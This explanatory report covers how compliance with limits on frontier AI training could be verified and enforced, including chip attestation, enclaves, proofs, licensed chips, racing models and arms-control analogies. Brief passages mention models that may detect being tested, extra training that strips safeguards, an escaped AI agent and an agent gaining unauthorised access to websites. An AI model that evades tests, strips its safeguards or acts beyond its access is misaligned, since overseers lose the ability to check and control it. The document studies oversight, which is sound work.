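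Such proofs take a lot of computing power, and in 2023 Shavit ruled them out for frontier training. The following year, the research system Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image model with ten million weights, and another system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one answer from a language model with 13 billion weights. Newer systems may be faster, but a model with a trillion weights is 100,000 times larger than the one Kaizen handled, and its training takes many steps. Some proofs also establish less than they seem to. Kimpson and colleagues mention research showing that a "hollow" model can use little computing power to pass a proof designed for a real one.

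| Method | What goes in | What the overseer learns | What stays secret | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A hash of the software on a chip | Which software is running, and on which machine | Data and weights | Common and cheap, but only as reliable as the chip's security |
| Secure enclave | The developer's weights and the evaluator's tests | The result of a program both sides approved | Weights and test questions | Available on some AI chips; researchers have often broken similar technology |
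| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights and a record of the computation | That the committed weights gave the stated result | Weights | Demonstrated on small and medium-sized models; too slow for frontier training |

### Six layers of checks

Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining them in six layers. In their scheme, overseers must confirm that the developer did the work it declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that nothing else ran in the known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres. Each layer could contribute to all four tasks.

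| Layer | What it would provide | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Basic versions exist, but are probably not secure enough | Hardware flaws often can't be repaired after manufacture |
| Devices that tap the network | Samples of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Needs development and testing | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
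| Power meters and other sensors, with re-runs of declared work | An estimate of total computing to set against the declared total | Needs development and testing | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of violations | Could start soon | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Could start soon | Staff may lie successfully |
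| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and other intelligence | Already exists | Other parties can't easily check the findings |

A developer that wanted to cheat would do so in the way least likely to be caught. Suppose the overseer would detect 95% of false declarations, 95% of breaches in declared work and 90% of undeclared work in known data centres, but only 30% of hidden data centres. The developer would build a hidden data centre, so the system would catch only 30% of serious violations. Adding a second, independent method that also detects 30% of hidden data centres would raise this to 51%. The second method would help less if both relied on the same incomplete register of chips.

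If one layer is missing, the others can still do its job, but with less certainty. Removing the only good method for a task does more damage. For example, inspectors learn much less from power meters if they cannot also re-run the declared work.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic about how soon such checks could work. They judged that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. In their design, equipment in the developer's data centre records hashes of all the relevant data and code. The developer later reveals the originals inside a neutral data centre, which the parties build and guard together, and agreed programs there check them against the rules. The hashes could come from secure features of the AI chips or from separate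 devices on the network. Harack and colleagues think the separate devices might take only months to develop and install, while new chip features would take years to spread.

The two groups disagree about the chips already in use. Harack and colleagues think the chips' security features could allow checks to start quickly, at least for part of the world's computing power. Baker and colleagues expect those features to be breakable, and calculate that replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Their caution seems justified when a developer has months alone with the hardware. Harack and colleagues would therefore require inspection and constant monitoring of the equipment, but that means installing much of the infrastructure that using existing chips was supposed to avoid. The groups' agreement on other points is not entirely independent, since Miles Brundage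 co-wrote both reports.

Researchers have since developed some of the missing parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic in and out of a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides trust, which would remove one obstacle to the network devices. The method provides raw evidence that others must interpret, and it does not detect undeclared data centres. The work on power meters, which Baker co-wrote, also clarifies the limits of one layer. These components do not yet form a system that an overseer could install at a frontier developer.

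### What a limit on computing power misses

Even a perfect system of this kind would show only which computation took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for safety, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly. A developer could train a dangerous model well below the limit or a harmless one above it. Overseers could instead run safety tests in an enclave, which would show that nobody had altered the tests or the scores, but the model might still detect that it was being tested.

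The limit also has little effect on small jobs, such as the brief extra training that can remove a model's safeguards. Shavit acknowledges that the owner of a forbidden model can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. His scheme covers a training run split between several data centres if they all use monitored chips. It would not cover training on consumer chips, though in 2023 this was much slower and more expensive.

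Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years. The model would be just as dangerous but would fall below even the EU's threshold.

A limit on training would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing models it had already trained, on computers it was entitled to use.

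### Chips that somebody else can switch off

The methods described so far can reveal a violation but can't stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a stronger proposal, in which each AI chip needs a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically. If the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. To enforce the sample promise, a regulator could refuse to renew the licences of the chips used for a halted run until the safeguards were in place. The paper quotes an assessment that describes such remote enforcement as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

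Control over chip licences would also give the regulator a great deal of power. A government could shut down a company, or another country's AI industry, for reasons unrelated to safety. Anyone who stole the signing key could do the same, and an administrative mistake could stop innocent customers' work on the same chips.

One safeguard requires several authorities to approve each decision. If five authorities must all sign a renewal, any one of them can switch off the chips, and if each independently misses 1% of its deadlines, about 5% of renewals will fail by accident. If any three signatures are enough, accidental failures become very rare, but three authorities can license a run that the other two consider dangerous. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of shared control over training runs, and its list of unsolved problems includes what to do when an authority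 fails to respond.

Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version. The developer would issue the licences itself, using a small number of designated chips, and the overseer could monitor those chips but not block anything. This would give the overseer a second way to detect unregistered data centres, because their chips would also need licences.

Monitoring devices raise privacy concerns even if they can't switch anything off. A device that records network traffic could also be used to steal weights or read customers' conversations. Baker and colleagues recommend publishing simple designs for both sides to examine, dismantling a random sample of devices, and strictly limiting the data that can leave the building.

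Shavit would exempt personal computers because enforcing rules on them would require more surveillance than he considers acceptable. That exemption will become harder to maintain as algorithms improve, since overseers will have to monitor ever smaller training runs to control the same capability. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit can hold back a given capability forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before many others can build comparable ones.

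## Restraint agreed between rivals

If chip records and power meters can prove to a government that a developer has stopped a training run, they can prove it to the developer's rivals too. Such proof could matter to a company like Anthropic, whose policy doesn't require it to delay when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. But the proof will persuade a developer to stop only if the developer prefers a joint halt to winning alone.

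### Two games with similar payoffs

Suppose two developers have reached the threshold in the sample promise, and each must decide whether to halt or continue without seeing what the other does. The table gives one developer's payoffs in two possible games. The other developer's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 | 4 |
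| Only the rival halts | 4 | 3 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 |
| Only this developer halts | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. Proof that the rival has halted doesn't change this, because continuing alone is worth 4 and halting together is worth 3. The developers would need a penalty that makes continuing alone worth less than halting together.

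In the assurance game, each developer wants to halt if the other does. If a developer thinks its rival will halt with probability q, halting is worth 4q on average and continuing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so it halts when q is at least 2/3. A developer that puts the chance at 60% will continue, and so will a rival that reasons the same way, although both would prefer that both halt. Credible evidence that the other will halt is enough to solve this problem, so the developers don't need a court or fines.

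It is unclear which game in game theory best describes the competition between AI developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing assume the same payoffs, but argues that they may overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that racing makes their opponents race too.

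Whether a shared halt is better than winning alone also depends on the danger of racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competing countries, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that winning alone is worth 10 without that risk and a shared halt is worth 6. The risk reduces the value of winning alone to 8.5 minus 15% of the harm from a catastrophe, so a shared halt is better if that harm exceeds about 17. Two developers who disagree only about how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore be in different games, with one preferring to win alone and the other preferring a shared halt.

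Developers' public statements don't show which game they are in. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but a developer in either game gains if its rivals believe this and stop. Accepting inspections is better evidence, because the developer gives up the chance to continue in secret.

People also react to rivals in ways these payoffs leave out. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. These patterns came from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they only suggest how companies might behave.

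### How soon a rival must find out

Developers can change course if they discover that a rival has cheated, so the rival benefits from cheating only until it is discovered. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does.

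If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, universal racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are stable. In one example, two firms that start level each earn 0.400 by pacing together and 0.345 by racing, relative to their initial profits. Both would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone, because even a firm with a small lead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing.

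Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a company keeps a new model hidden for a while before releasing it. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds. With the profit figures from their example and a constant risk of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, pacing can survive a delay of up to 0.61 time units. If the risk is 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. These units don't correspond to calendar time, but when the danger seems a third smaller, rivals must find out about a new model roughly seven times as fast. Long periods of secret internal deployment could therefore make an agreement fail even when both firms want it.

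Faster disclosure makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, since racing remains stable at every delay in the intermediate range. The model also assumes that safety research catches up during a pause. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that remain exposed to danger after they stop, and finds that a severe but constant risk cannot end the race, because firms that already live with such a risk have little left to lose.

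### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Information about a rival's progress can have the opposite effect from information about its compliance. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which appeared as a journal article in 2016, studied teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model makes these assumptions:

- Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
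- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity.

When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. If every team knows every other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. Any more caution would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

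The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum enmity (e = 1), μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Maximum enmity (e = 1), μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5), μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when developers know nothing about their abilities, but real developers have some idea of their own, so the last two columns are more relevant. In those columns, openness nearly triples the risk in the second row and reduces it in the third.

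The teams in this model cannot agree to stop, and the information they receive is about capability. The model is therefore a reason to be careful about showing rivals each other's test scores, but not a reason to avoid telling them that a particular training run has halted.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck. If a state leads by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1, and over 99% when m is 10. They find public information safer than private information except when small leads are highly decisive. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close.

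Ignorance can also make people race against a rival who is barely competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a model, inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which a leader that is far enough ahead gives a laggard some technology in return for dropping out of the race. But sharing can backfire if the laggard stays in. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard with a moderately hostile rival uses a risky technology only if it catches up. If an inspection leaked the leader's methods, the laggard could catch up and use the technology, which is the danger the inspection was meant to prevent.

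### What an inspection gives away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons even when both sides would save money. Fear of cheating is part of the answer. A state could dispel that fear by opening its sites to inspectors, but they may also learn things that would help an attacker. A workable deal needs enough transparency to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

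Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, their condition for deterring secret cheating is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that monitoring detects it, and k is its cost. G is the cheat's gain from success, compared with being caught and punished. S is the value the deal saves, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1. If the effort has a 20% chance of success, monitoring must detect at least 38% of cheating. If the chance rises to 30%, it must detect at least 71%. Now suppose any inspection able to detect more than 60% would expose the inspected state to attack. A deal is then possible in the first case but not in the second.

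Coe and Vaynman support the theory with historical cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

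AI developers could face a severe trade-off between proving compliance and protecting their secrets, because the code and training records they would need to show are also what a competitor would most like to copy. A secure enclave or a neutral data centre would reduce the problem by reporting only whether the developer kept to the agreed limit.

### Nuclear safeguards and the biological weapons ban

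The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras to detect whether enough has gone missing to make a bomb (about 8 kilograms of plutonium, for example). Before 1991 Iraq evaded these checks at sites it hadn't declared, so the agency later sought wider access. The agency still can't punish breaches itself and must refer them to the UN Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

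The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would miss cheats while endangering trade secrets and its defences against biological attack. This argument closely resembles Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

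A large training run is like making nuclear material in that it takes time and needs big, recognisable buildings. Research on better algorithms, or a short round of extra training, is more like work in a biology laboratory.

The nuclear comparison fails in other respects. Model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied in minutes, so inspectors who find every chip idle may still have missed a stolen or hidden model. The IAEA also knows roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the computing power needed for a dangerous model is uncertain and falling. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of limiting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones, and in AI the same model may serve both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while an agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain those leading the field.

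### Proposals to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The tools are meant for slowing down if that becomes necessary (Nolan 2026), and signing the letter does not commit anyone to a halt.

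Amodei went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in companies, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could take the first step alone and has done so. The second depends on rivals and competition law, and the third on governments. The essay sets out the order in which to build restraint but proposes no penalty for a developer that refuses to join.

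Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose something closer to a shared version of the sample promise:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain work.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the capability and develop safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the safeguards meet agreed standards.

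The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty. Only the last two deal directly with rivals' inability to inspect one another, because an auditor or regulator can check everyone. Developers who used a shared auditor would still need a contract that specifies what happens to a company that ignores a failed test.

Some proposals would bind states. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to AI Safety Newsletter. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft agreement. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks chips and bans research that would undermine the limits. The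 researchers acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Threats of sabotage

States might restrain each other without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that sees a rival racing for dominance sabotages the rival's AI project. The sabotage might begin with cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Each side holds back because it expects the other to attack if it doesn't.

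Nuclear deterrence mainly requires a state to know who attacked it. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI development must judge what the rival's data centre is doing before any harm has occurred, and opacity makes mistakes likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the rival is carrying out a forbidden run, and that intelligence services detect 80% of such runs but also raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. After an alarm, the chance that the run is real is 0.04/0.135, or about 30%, so a state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time, and the victim might retaliate. Threats of sabotage therefore need good verification as much as a treaty does.

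### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban. A developer can lawfully pause by itself, but agreeing a release date with a rival could break these laws because customers may get a worse product for longer.

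An agreement between rivals may break competition law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that forbade competitive bidding, and rejected its defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, which weakened a protection, an AI pause would be meant to strengthen one, but it would also limit technical competition.

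EU competition law allows some agreements whose benefits reach consumers and outweigh the harm. Developers would probably face less legal risk if they agreed on test methods and let an independent body hold the results than if their managers exchanged plans. A law that ordered every developer to halt would avoid most of the problem, because the companies would be obeying the state instead of making a deal with each other. The White House Accord is voluntary, so the president's signature doesn't by itself exempt the companies' meetings from competition laws.

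### Washington and Beijing

At a summit that ended on 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Both countries also promised another exchange in or by November.

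Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He said a likely trigger for notification is an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country.

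*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries also expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. After Trump met Xi Jinping in China later that month, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. It isn't clear whether the formal round promised for November took place.

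None of these understandings limits a training run or lets either side inspect the other. A warning channel could still prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in the same week that Bessent described the agreement. Such controls may preserve an American lead, but they also give China a reason to hide how much computing power it has.

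### The case against slowing together

A halt delays useful products as well as dangerous ones. If a year's delay forgoes benefits worth 1 unit, and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. People who think the risk is tiny, or that safety research can't make progress without newer models, will doubt that a delay lowers it that much. The pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model is valuable because safety keeps improving while capability stays fixed.

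Developers outside the agreement could catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AI with general abilities, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few could afford a frontier training run, so the more immediate worry is a capable rival that cheats. Suppose the side that halts takes six months to discover the cheating. If it began with a nine-month lead, it is still three months ahead when it resumes, but if it began with a three-month lead, it is now three months behind. A side with a narrow lead therefore has a strong reason to demand fast verification, and a reason to refuse a deal without it.

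Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh fear that government intervention would mainly protect established firms, an objection also made to licensing. A freeze on capability would let the leaders keep selling their best models while newcomers waited. An agreement could reduce this advantage by letting followers catch up to the limit, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. But that would spread dangerous capabilities to more companies.

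An international body that enforced a halt could abuse its power, just as a regulator that controls chip licences could, and it might also exempt its strongest members' military projects. In an earlier essay, Amodei favoured an alliance of democracies against autocracies. The Decoder observes that the essay presents the state as both a protector and a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny.
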